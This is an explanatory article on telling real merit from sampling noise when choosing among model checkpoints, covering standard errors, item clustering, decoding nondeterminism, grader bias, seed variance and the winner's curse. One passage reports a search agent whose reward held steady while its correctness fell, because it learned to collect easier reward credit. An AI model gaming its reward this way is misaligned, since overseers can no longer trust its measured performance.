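# Telling real merit from sampling noise when choosing among model checkpoints

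## What a checkpoint's score measures, and what luck adds to it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints and usually keep one. To choose it, they run each candidate on an evaluation, a finite set of questions, tasks or test prompts (here called items), and compare scores. A checkpoint's score is its average result across the items. Another set of items, drawn just as fairly, would have produced a somewhat different score, so the top checkpoint ranks first partly on merit and partly by luck.

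Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case that illustrates most of the problem. Verma used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In reinforcement learning, a program grades the model's attempts and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. Verma tried several variants of the training recipe and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each of several public collections. The step-750 checkpoint of the fifth variant, v5, scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, or roughly 24 and 15 right answers out of 36. On 500 questions per collection, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and checkpoints of similar quality swapped places in the ranking.

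The broad result held, since v5 was still the best variant of its family. But two evaluations of v5, both on 500 questions per collection, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma suspects a difference in the question files, the tool description, the code that extracts answers, the checkpoint directory or the state of the search index, and declines to say which average is right.

### True merit and the standard error

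Nobody choosing a checkpoint cares much about 36 particular trivia questions. They stand in for all the questions that users might ask. The true merit of a checkpoint is the average it would obtain with unlimited fresh items from the intended kind of task, and unlimited fresh responses to them. No one can observe it directly. What an evaluation yields is

score = true merit + sampling noise,

where sampling noise is the random difference that comes from measuring only finitely often.

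*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its *New Report* of February 2026, which separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar ones). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer choosing a checkpoint almost always needs to know more than benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is occasionally all that matters, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-theory test whose full list of questions is public.

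The standard error is the typical size of the noise. For items marked right or wrong it has a simple formula. If a checkpoint gets a share p of items right in the long run, the result on one item has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides that variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

In practice the observed score replaces the unknown p. The table gives the standard error at p = 0.5, where it is largest. The last column gives the usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way.

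| Items (n) | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 | ±16.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

Suppose Verma's 500-question results are close to the truth. The standard error on 36 questions is then about 8 points for both collections. The fall on TriviaQA is about 1.3 standard errors and the fall on Natural Questions about 0.8, and neither is surprising on its own. We should also expect both scores to fall, because Verma was looking at peaks, and the top score among several noisy ones tends to exceed that checkpoint's true merit (the winner's curse). Luck is therefore enough to explain the shrinkage, but it may not be the only cause. Two 500-question evaluations of v5 disagree for unknown reasons, so conditions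 may also have changed between the 36-question results and the later ones.

Scores can contain this kind of noise even when the model's answers involve no randomness. Wang imagines two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. The standard deviation of each count is 5, so a different hundred questions could easily reverse the gap of 2. For the same reason, a smooth rise in score over training doesn't prove that the scores are precise, though people often assume it does. Every point on the curve usually comes from the same items, so the curve can't show how much the choice of items matters.

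The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is often false. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 when treating the items as independent. Item choice and grouping are only two of several sources of noise.

### Why there are so many candidates

Noise of a few points matters more when developers are choosing among many similar checkpoints, as they usually are. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example answers. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best-scoring and worst-scoring checkpoints was 3.5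 points.

A developer can also produce more candidates by repeating the run with another random seed, the number that sets, for example, the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats starting weights, data order and the step at which training stops as separate reasons why scores vary. The developer can also change the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. One of Verma's 500-question comparisons covered 20 configurations. Population-based training automates this process by training several models in parallel, replacing those that score worse with copies of those that score better, and changing hyperparameters along the way.

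The selection set is the set of items whose scores decide which checkpoint to keep. A held-out set contains items used in neither training nor selection, which a developer needs for an unbiased check on the choice. Chang and colleagues kept the two apart. In their mathematical runs, the selection set had a little over 300 examples, which implies a standard error of up to 2.9 points on a single score, nearly as large as the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst checkpoints. Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat less noisy than this suggests, because all the checkpoints in a run are scored on the same items and share some of the sampling error. When they picked the checkpoint with the most right answers on the selection set and tested it on independent items, it beat the run's final checkpoint by an average of 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The scores varied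 along the run, but this result doesn't settle whether choosing by them was any better than keeping the final checkpoint.

### Luck that stays in the weights

Luck can affect both a checkpoint's training and its measurement. A fortunate seed can lead to weights that really are better, and this counts as true merit because users benefit from it on every new task. Only luck in measurement is a problem for the person choosing. It occurs when the selection set happens to suit one checkpoint, which raises that checkpoint's score without making it better on new tasks.

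*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tests whether high-scoring seeds produce better networks or are just lucky on the test set. Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. Networks that were really better should have done well on both. But the top quarter on the first half was only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage was luck in measurement.

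That result does not always hold. Jordan also estimated how much the networks differed in true merit for several kinds of training. In the table, spread is the standard deviation across runs in percentage points, and the last column is the ratio of the squares of the other two.

| What the runs trained | Spread of scores | Spread of true merit | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 passes over the data | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
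| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The last column is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are two sizes of one older language model, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reliability is 7% for BERT-Base and 86% for BERT-Large. Training many times and keeping the best therefore makes sense for BERT-Large but achieves almost nothing for BERT-Base, where the top 15% of seeds on the selection items were only 0.09 points better than average on the test items. Short, unfinished training left large real differences between the image classifiers, and long training removed most of them. Jordan compared the end points of separate runs, so these proportions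 may not hold for neighbouring checkpoints of a single run, but they vary too much to assume in general that a gap between scores is mostly noise or mostly real.

A recent language-model case looks more like BERT-Large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items. They put the sampling error for a benchmark of that size at ±3.4 points, so the draw of items is unlikely to explain the low score. The low-scoring run also omitted the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% for the others. That run had bad luck in training, and the resulting weakness would persist in deployment. The difference between 76.2 and 76.4 is too small to favor either of the other runs.

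### The checkpoint and the recipe that made it

A developer who has to ship a model can take one of the two good checkpoints from those three Greek runs and ignore the third. A researcher who wants to know whether the recipe works has to count the bad run too, because the next person to follow the recipe may get the same outcome. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read their result as roughly one run in three landing some 8 points low. Three runs give only a loose estimate, but that risk is important to know about when judging a recipe.

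Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, formally distinguish the merit of a fitted model from the merit of the algorithm that produced it. A fitted model's merit is its expected performance on new data, with the model held fixed. The algorithm's merit is the average of that expected performance over all the models it might have produced from new training data and seeds. Researchers often state a conclusion about the algorithm but support it with a held-out test of one model, which is valid only for that model. With a million held-out items, we could measure the merit of the 68.7% checkpoint very precisely, but we would learn almost nothing about how other models from the same algorithm would perform.

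Learning about the recipe takes more training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with run-to-run variation as large as theirs, confirming the largest effect they had seen (6.3 points) would take about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both were more than they could run. More generally, Luo and Barber prove that if one can only run a training procedure and examine its output, no test can reveal much about the procedure's average merit unless the available data are many times larger than a single training set.

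Choosing among checkpoints is easier than comparing the recipes that produced them. A checkpoint's weights no longer change, so we need only a large enough held-out set to find out how good it is. But comparing the best checkpoint of recipe A with an ordinary checkpoint of recipe B doesn't show that A is the better recipe.

### Noise and wrong measurements

Collecting more items drives sampling noise towards zero but does not change an error in what the evaluation measures. Statisticians call such an error bias, and including it adds a third term to the equation: score = true merit + bias + sampling noise.

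Verma reports a run of the search agent in which the reward, the grade that the training program assigned, held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward combined credit for correctness with credit for behavior such as using the retrieved text and avoiding wasteful searches, and the model learned to collect the easier credit. A larger sample would only have made the estimate of the reward more precise. In another of Verma's examples, a trained reasoning model looked broken because the evaluation cut off its output after 512 tokens (word fragments), often before the answer had appeared, and then used a loose rule to find an answer in what remained. With room for 2,048 tokens, reasoning mode off and a strict rule, it scored 90.5% and the model it started from scored 89.5%, a difference well within the noise. A third model scored 16.7 points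 above its starting point under one way of generating answers, but 23.6 points below it with reasoning mode on.

Both numbers in that last example may be right, because they measure different things, and the developer has to decide which one resembles the intended use. A finding by Kirouane and Petrocheilos calls for the same decision. On a logic test, changing the seed cut one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without changing its results on the other statements. They attribute the drop to a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown", not to a loss of ability. The shift is in the weights and will recur on fresh items, so it isn't noise. Whether it lowers the checkpoint's true merit depends on whether the intended task is that test or reasoning more broadly.

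Verma's two averages for v5 differ by 7.7 points, and the gap has not been explained. At an accuracy near 30%, 500 questions from one collection give a standard error of about 2 points, and an average over several collections has a smaller one, so the draw of questions alone is very unlikely to account for the gap. Running a few thousand more questions through either version of the evaluation would make that version's average more precise but would not explain the gap. That requires comparing the files and settings of the two evaluations to find out what changed.

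## Where the noise in a score comes from and how to measure it

A checkpoint's score can change for six main reasons. Four affect only the measurement, and the other two alter the weights, so the new checkpoint may really be better or worse. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) calls variation in the measurement "evaluation instability" and variation in the weights "parameter instability".

| What varies | Does the checkpoint change? | How to see the effect |
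|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | No | Compare results across items |
| Random sampling of responses | No | Collect several responses to each item |
| Inference at temperature zero | No | Evaluate the same checkpoint twice |
| Grader error | No | Inspect graded answers and count the cut-off ones |
| Step at which training stops | Yes | Score several neighbouring checkpoints |
| Training seed | Yes | Repeat the training run |

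### Items and responses

A language model normally picks each token at random, following the probabilities it has computed, so the same checkpoint can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. An item's solve rate is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. If a developer runs n items and collects k responses to each, then

variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n,

where B is the variance of solve rates between items and W is the average variance within an item.

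To see why, consider one item with solve rate p. A single right-or-wrong response has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k responses has variance p(1 − p)/k. The mean of this variance over all items is W/k. The solve rate also varies with the item drawn, which adds B. Averaging n independent items then divides the total by n. Wang calls B the data variance and W the prediction variance. With one response per item, the total before dividing by n is B + W, which equals p(1 − p) with p now the checkpoint's overall success rate, so the formula reduces to the simpler one for the standard error.

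One response per item is therefore enough to estimate the standard error, but not to determine what causes it. The table shows the standard errors, in points, for three imaginary checkpoints, each with a true merit of 50%, on a 200-item evaluation.

| Responses per item (k) | Always right on half the items, always wrong on the rest (B = 0.25, W = 0) | Mixed (B = W = 0.125) | Even chance on every item (B = 0, W = 0.25) |
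|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature, which makes the model stick more closely to its most probable tokens, tends to move noise from W (response noise) to B (item noise) without removing much of it. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Response noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Unlike averaging more responses, lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and therefore what the evaluation measures.

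### Estimating B and W

A developer needs at least two responses per item to separate the two components. Suppose the checkpoint gets a share qᵢ of its k responses to item i right. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Compute qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) for each item, average over items, and multiply by k/(k − 1). This gives W. The multiplier is there because a few responses to an item vary less around their own average than around the true solve rate.
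2. Compute the variance of the qᵢ across items. Call it S².
3. Subtract: B = S² − W/k. The subtraction is necessary because S² includes some response noise as well as real differences between items.

The standard error of the score is √(S²/n), which doesn't require splitting the variance into B and W, but the split is useful for planning. Suppose 200 items with four responses each give S² = 0.16 and W = 0.12. Then B = 0.16 − 0.12/4 = 0.13, and the standard error is 2.8 points. Unlimited responses per item would only reduce it to √(0.13/200), or 2.5 points, so adding items would be more useful.

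A common shortcut is to run the whole evaluation several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. This misses B completely, because every run uses the same items. It also estimates the response noise poorly. Wang simulated 100 items with five runs and estimated the variance both from the five totals and item by item. The estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimates, or about 22 times the standard deviation, because they used only five numbers while the item-by-item method used all 500 responses.

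### Items that share a source

Questions about one passage are not independent draws, because a checkpoint that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The same can happen with translations of one question, variants of one template or programming tasks from one code repository. A developer can identify the unit of sampling by imagining a new version of the evaluation. If it would have new passages, each with its own questions, then the unit is the passage, and the standard error has to reflect the number of passages.

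The clustered standard error does this. For each group g, add up the differences between its items' results and the overall score, and call the sum D_g. Then

clustered standard error = √( Σ D_g² ) / n.

The formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error when results within a group are unrelated, because their differences tend to cancel inside D_g. If the items succeed and fail together, the differences add up before squaring and the standard error grows. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten questions per passage with a correlation of 0.2 would multiply the variance by 2.8. Miller's two standard errors for DROP imply a factor of about nine, as if the benchmark had a ninth of its nominal number of questions. The formula needs a good number of groups and is unreliable with only five or six.

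Repeated responses to the same item are the simplest example of a group. A developer who treats four responses to each of 200 items as 800 independent results would report a standard error of 1.8 points for the mixed checkpoint in the table above, when the correct figure is 2.8. Wang's measurements correctly account for repeated responses but not for items that share a source, so they would probably understate the noise on a benchmark like DROP.

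### Inference at temperature zero

Many developers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most probable token (greedy decoding). Even then, its answer to the same prompt often varies between runs. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

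In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this noise matters in self-training, where a model learns from its own solutions. They tracked which mathematics problems Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gained and lost over three rounds of self-training. Because noise can also produce apparent gains and losses, they added a frozen control, a copy of the model that received no self-training but was evaluated with the same problems, prompt, sampling settings and grader. Any change in the frozen model's results must come from the measurement.

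The frozen model answered 200 problems twice with greedy decoding. Between the two runs, 15 answers (7.5%) changed, nine from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Repeating the comparison twice gave 8.0% and 4.5%. Sending requests one by one instead of 64 at a time cut the number of changed answers from 16 (8.0%) to 4 (2.0%), so batching was the main cause but not the only one. The suspected cause of the remaining changes is other customers' requests on the same hosted service, or the software beneath it.

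Gains and losses partly cancel in the average score, so nine losses and six gains lower it by only 1.5 points. But if a developer had trained the model between the two passes, the same result would have looked as if training had destroyed nine abilities and created six. Whether a single problem counts as lost or learned can be almost meaningless. The frozen model "lost" one problem that it solved in 89.8% of sampled attempts both before and after, and "learned" another on which its success rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

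Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the single greedy answer with 128 sampled responses per problem. Under their rule, an unsolved problem counts as solved only once its solve rate reaches 59%, and a solved problem counts as lost only when its rate drops below 41%. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them about half the time, 18.9% of the frozen model's verdicts changed under greedy decoding. The new rule reduced this to 0.8%.

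### How often to measure the control

Scores from a frozen control model are noisy too. Xu and colleagues used an existing method to count problems that training had made solvable for the first time. It counts a problem if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. They applied it to 60 problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. The frozen model failed all 128 attempts on 25 of the problems, but solved 7 of those 25 in a second evaluation. By the method's criterion, 28% of the 25 problems had become newly solvable, even though the model had received no further training.

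Each of the seven had exactly one success in 128 attempts. Requiring two successes brought the frozen model's rate to zero, but only in a single comparison. Every experiment in the project had begun by evaluating this untrained model, so the researchers already had eleven separate evaluations of it, which make 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs, the rate averaged 5.8% and reached 13.6% at worst. One of the self-training runs had scored 4.8% on this measure, which is less than the frozen model averages by luck, though it looks like a small success against a control of zero.

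With only four evaluations of the frozen model, the estimated rate could fall anywhere between 2.2% and 9.8%, depending on which four were used. Xu and colleagues found that they needed nine evaluations to stay within two percentage points of the rate estimated from all eleven. Nine may still be too few, because any nine of the eleven share most of their data with the full set and so are bound to agree with it fairly closely. A fresh set of nine would probably differ from it more.

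The control also has to match the experiment's design. On the 1,163 problems, comparing two evaluations of the frozen model gave 5 apparent losses. But the trained models had four checkpoints each, so there were more chances for noise to produce a change. A sequence of four evaluations of the frozen model gave a median of 8 apparent losses.

A good deal of real change remained after these controls. After one kind of self-training, which used only the model's own solutions that reached the known answer, the average solve rate on the 1,163 problems rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. The model gained 149 problems and lost 106. In more than half of the losses, the solve rate fell by more than the frozen model's had on any problem in 20 comparisons. A model's average can therefore rise even though it gets worse on many problems, although the counts would be lower on an ordinary benchmark with fewer problems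 near 50%.

Xu and colleagues also found that learning from a larger model's solutions improved results on more of the rarely solved problems than self-training did. They pooled all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for 1,408 attempts per AIME problem, and tested each problem for an improvement over that baseline. They found no improvements when they applied the same test to the frozen model. The untrained model had solved 22 of the problems at most five times each in 1,408 attempts. Learning from the larger model improved results on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the seed, while self-training improved results on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. These results come from short training runs on one family of models.

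### Grader error

The grader marks each response right or wrong, usually by extracting a final answer and comparing it with the correct one. If it is too strict in the same way for every checkpoint, all the scores fall but the differences between them mostly remain. If it makes mistakes at random, problems switch between right and wrong even though the checkpoint hasn't changed, which adds to W.

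When a program can't find a clearly marked answer, it commonly takes the last number in the response, which creates random mistakes. If the response was cut off halfway through its reasoning, taking the last number is close to guessing. Xu and colleagues stopped using this rule after finding that it had supplied 78% of all the extracted answers in one of their pilot runs.

A more serious error arises when a grader treats checkpoints differently. The model that learned from a larger one also picked up its long-winded style. After one round of training, the share of its responses that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and the grader marked these as wrong. By the end, its overall score had slipped from 55.0% to 54.6%, while accuracy among the responses that finished had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. The rise in accuracy probably overstates the improvement, because the model is more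 likely to finish on easy problems. Still, a developer who relied on the overall score would have rejected a checkpoint for being wordy. This error is bias, so repeating the evaluation would not have removed it.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Training keeps changing the weights, and scores move up and down as it does. During the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) varied over a range of 1.7 points. *Signal and Noise* turns this movement into a measure of how useful a benchmark is to a developer:

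noise = standard deviation of the scores of a run's last n checkpoints / their mean

signal = largest gap between any two models' final scores / the mean score of all the models

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

The signal is measured across models trained with similar amounts of computing power but with differences in, for example, their training data. Dividing by the mean allows comparison between benchmarks that use different units. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and CommonsenseQA have almost the same signal, at 0.054 and 0.056, but their noise is 0.004 and 0.010. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 14 for MMLU and 6 for CommonsenseQA.

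The signal-to-noise ratio helped predict whether small experiments would give the right answer. The researchers took models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had trained on 25 collections of text, and checked how often the small models ranked two collections in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in this agreement, while signal alone and noise alone were both poor predictors. A benchmark's ratio also depends on the models being tested. On a 500-problem mathematics test, it was 0.91 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters, so the typical variation within one run was larger than the gap between the best and worst models. For models of 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 4.45.

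The noise measure needs only one training run. To see whether it could stand in for measures that need several, the researchers trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores wobbled more at the end of a run also tended to vary more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. This is good evidence that the wobble can rank benchmarks by noisiness. It doesn't show that the wobble is as large as the variation between runs, so a developer shouldn't use the size of one as an estimate of the other.

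A larger benchmark is not always much less noisy. In tests on random subsets of existing benchmarks, every benchmark improved as the subsets grew to about 1,000 items, but some gained little after that. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions that a language model wrote, had more checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy. A 1,000-question sample of ARC-Easy also predicted the ranking of larger models better than MMLU did, with 90% fewer questions.

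This is consistent with the formula for the variance of a score, which describes a fixed checkpoint. More items do reduce B/n and W/(kn), but if the checkpoint itself gets better and worse from step to step, more items only measure those changes more precisely. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has little sampling noise but a lot of checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise. A benchmark can also have a steady training curve and a large B, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of noise. *Signal and Noise* also tests several ways of reducing checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, such as averaging the scores of successive checkpoints.

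*Signal and Noise* treats the wobble as a nuisance because its purpose is to compare training recipes. For someone choosing among the checkpoints of one run, part of the wobble may be real improvement worth keeping. A rough check is to compare the variance of the neighbouring scores with W/(kn), the variance that response noise alone would produce on a fixed set of items. If the scores vary much more than that, the checkpoints perform differently on those items, though they may still be equally good on new ones.

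### Training seed

Changing the seed changes every checkpoint in the run. Xu and colleagues used two self-training methods, with three seeds for each, and scored all six models on the same 175 problems. One method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the known answer. The other used no answer key and trained the model on its solutions that agreed with its most common answer.

| Self-training method | Change in accuracy, three seeds (points) | Problems lost per problem gained |
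|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +5.6, +5.6, +6.9 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.45 |
| Majority vote | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 | 0.55, 1.53, 1.33 |

With 128 responses to each of 175 problems, response noise adds at most about 0.3 points to the standard error of a score. That is too small to explain why majority voting gained 4.0 points with one seed and lost 2.8 with another, so the models really did differ on these problems. A researcher who had run only the first seed would have reported that majority voting works. An error bar would not have helped much. Resampling the problems for that seed gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for the ratio of losses to gains, and the other two seeds fell far outside it.

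A reinforcement-learning version of majority voting was even less predictable. On the AIME problems, all three seeds collapsed into endless repetition, one after the first round of training, one after the second and one after the third. The score of the seed that collapsed after the second round had just risen from 18.3% to 29.5%, and it then fell to 9.0%.

Jordan (2023) found that high-scoring seeds are often just lucky on the test set, which is the main reason to be cautious about calling differences between seeds merit. Jordan also proved that some variation in test scores is unavoidable. The proof relies on an observed property called class-wise calibration. If we train many image classifiers that differ only in their seeds, and 70% of them label a certain group of pictures "cat", then about 70% of those pictures will in fact be cats. This means that the networks disagree on the pictures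 they find hard, so each gets a slightly different selection of them right. On a finite test set, some will score higher by chance even if all are equally good. A simple linear model has no such variation, because training always reaches the same solution.

A seed can act like a random response. If it affects each item independently, the variance of scores across runs will be about W/n, where W now measures disagreement between runs on the same item. Real differences in merit add to that variance, because a better network tends to do better on many items at once.

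*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) later supported Jordan's finding with 10,000 training runs of image classifiers in each of several settings. In every setting, the variance in true merit was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores. These runs made at most 20 passes over the data, whereas Jordan's runs of similar length still differed a good deal in true merit. The newer training method learns faster, so the differences in true merit probably depend on how close training is to finishing rather than how long it has lasted.

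The evidence on language models is thinner and mixed. Wang took pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and tested whether their scores differed significantly. If seeds made no real difference, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. On Natural Questions, more pairs did than chance would predict, so some seeds really were better than others. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, fewer did than chance would predict. Seed variation can therefore be real on one benchmark and only noise on another, so a developer has to check it on the evaluation they will use to choose.

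## Why the best-scoring checkpoint looks better than it is

If a developer picks a checkpoint before looking at any results, its score is about as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer instead looks at 16 scores and keeps the highest, the noise in that score is positive on average, even though the noise in each separate score averages zero. This happens because a checkpoint is much more likely to come first when noise raises its score than when noise lowers it. The size of this bias, called the winner's curse, depends on the number of candidates, how much they really differ and how noisy their scores are.

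### How much of the lead is luck

Suppose K checkpoints are equally good, and their scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise with standard error e. The top scorer's expected lead over the group average is then κ × e, where κ is the expected value of the highest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. κ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With 16 checkpoints, 200 items and accuracy near 50%, e is about 3.5 points, so noise alone gives the top scorer an expected lead of about 6.2 points.

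Now let the checkpoints differ. Suppose their true merits are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the real spread. Each score is then the sum of two independent quantities, merit and noise, so its variance is s² + e², and

measured lead = κ × √(s² + e²).

To find how much of this is real, consider all the checkpoints that might have obtained a certain high score. Some are good, and others are mediocre but lucky. Under normal distributions, each point by which a score exceeds the group average corresponds, in expectation, to s²/(s² + e²) points of true merit. (This is the slope of the regression line of merit on score: the covariance of the two, s², divided by the variance of the scores.) The fraction is the reliability, so

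real lead = κ × √(s² + e²) × s²/(s² + e²).

If the real spread among the 16 checkpoints is 2 points, the measured lead is 1.77 × √(4 + 12.5), or about 7.2 points. The reliability is 4/16.5, or 24%, so the real lead is about 1.7 points and the rest is luck. The measured lead is only a point larger than it was for 16 identical checkpoints, so the developer can learn very little from its size about whether the candidates differ. Jordan's estimates of reliability ran from 5% to 86%, and over that range a 7-point lead could mean a real lead of anywhere from less than half a point to six points.

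The exact figures depend on the normal distributions, but the direction of the error does not. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the checkpoint with the top score and B the one with the highest true merit. Then

score of W − merit of W ≥ score of W − merit of B ≥ score of B − merit of B.

The first step holds because B's merit is at least as high as W's, and the second because W's score is at least as high as B's. The last expression is the noise in B's score, which averages zero because the evaluation doesn't affect which checkpoint is B. The first expression is the winner's inflation, so the winner's inflation can't be negative on average. This holds as long as each score is unbiased, even if the noise is unequal across checkpoints, correlated or far from normal.

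Even a single candidate can produce a winner's curse if the developer keeps it only when it beats the incumbent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the comparison. It scores higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time, and the measured gain is then too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. The developer therefore sees an average improvement of about half a standard error after adopting a model that is one standard error worse.

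### From livestock to decision analysis

Animal breeders were using the same arithmetic in the 1930s. A breeder who mates only the heaviest animals finds that their offspring are heavier than the old average but lighter than their parents. The breeder's equation, which *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* credits to the geneticist Jay Lush, is

R = h²S.

In breeding, the selection differential S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and the response R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the variance that parents pass on. For checkpoints, S is the measured lead, R is the real lead and h² is the reliability. The analogy is slightly loose because an animal can have inborn advantages that its offspring don't inherit, while copying a checkpoint preserves everything.

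Economists and engineers encountered this problem when estimating monetary values. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding in the petroleum industry and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for capital projects. Smith and Winkler described the effect in general form and, *The optimizer's curse* (2026) suggests, named it. In their account, an analyst makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Anyone who regularly follows such advice should expect disappointment, even if nobody exaggerates and there are no rival bidders.

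When a chosen option does worse than estimated, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was biased estimates or selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, examined 5,610 decisions on transport projects, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives, where costs had overrun by $2.77 billion in total. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematically low estimates and the rest to selection. Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so this split depends on their statistical model. They also show that an analyst who compares estimates with outcomes only for the chosen alternatives will tend to overestimate systematic bias. Likewise, a developer who runs held-out tests only on winning checkpoints will usually see scores fall, and may look for leaked test items or a broken grader when selection is enough to explain the fall.

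### A wrong number and a wrong choice

The winner's curse makes the winning score too high, but that doesn't mean the developer passed over a better checkpoint. If the top scorer is also the best checkpoint available, the selection loss is zero even if the inflation is large.

The same model gives both quantities. Inflation is the measured lead minus the real lead:

inflation = κe² / √(s² + e²).

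For the selection loss, we need the true lead of the best checkpoint in the group. True merits have a standard deviation of s, so the best of K leads the average by κs. Subtracting the real lead of the checkpoint chosen gives

selection loss = κs − κs² / √(s² + e²).

Plant breeders use an equivalent formula. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as the product of selection intensity (here κ), accuracy, and the standard deviation of the true values. Accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true values, which in this model is the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 24%, the accuracy is 49%, so the chosen checkpoint has about half the lead that selecting with perfect information would give.

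The first row of the table is the worked example, and each other row changes one thing about it. All leads and losses are averages, in points, at accuracy near 50%.

| Candidates (K) | Items (n) | Real spread (s) | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 200 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
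| 16 | 50 | 2 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
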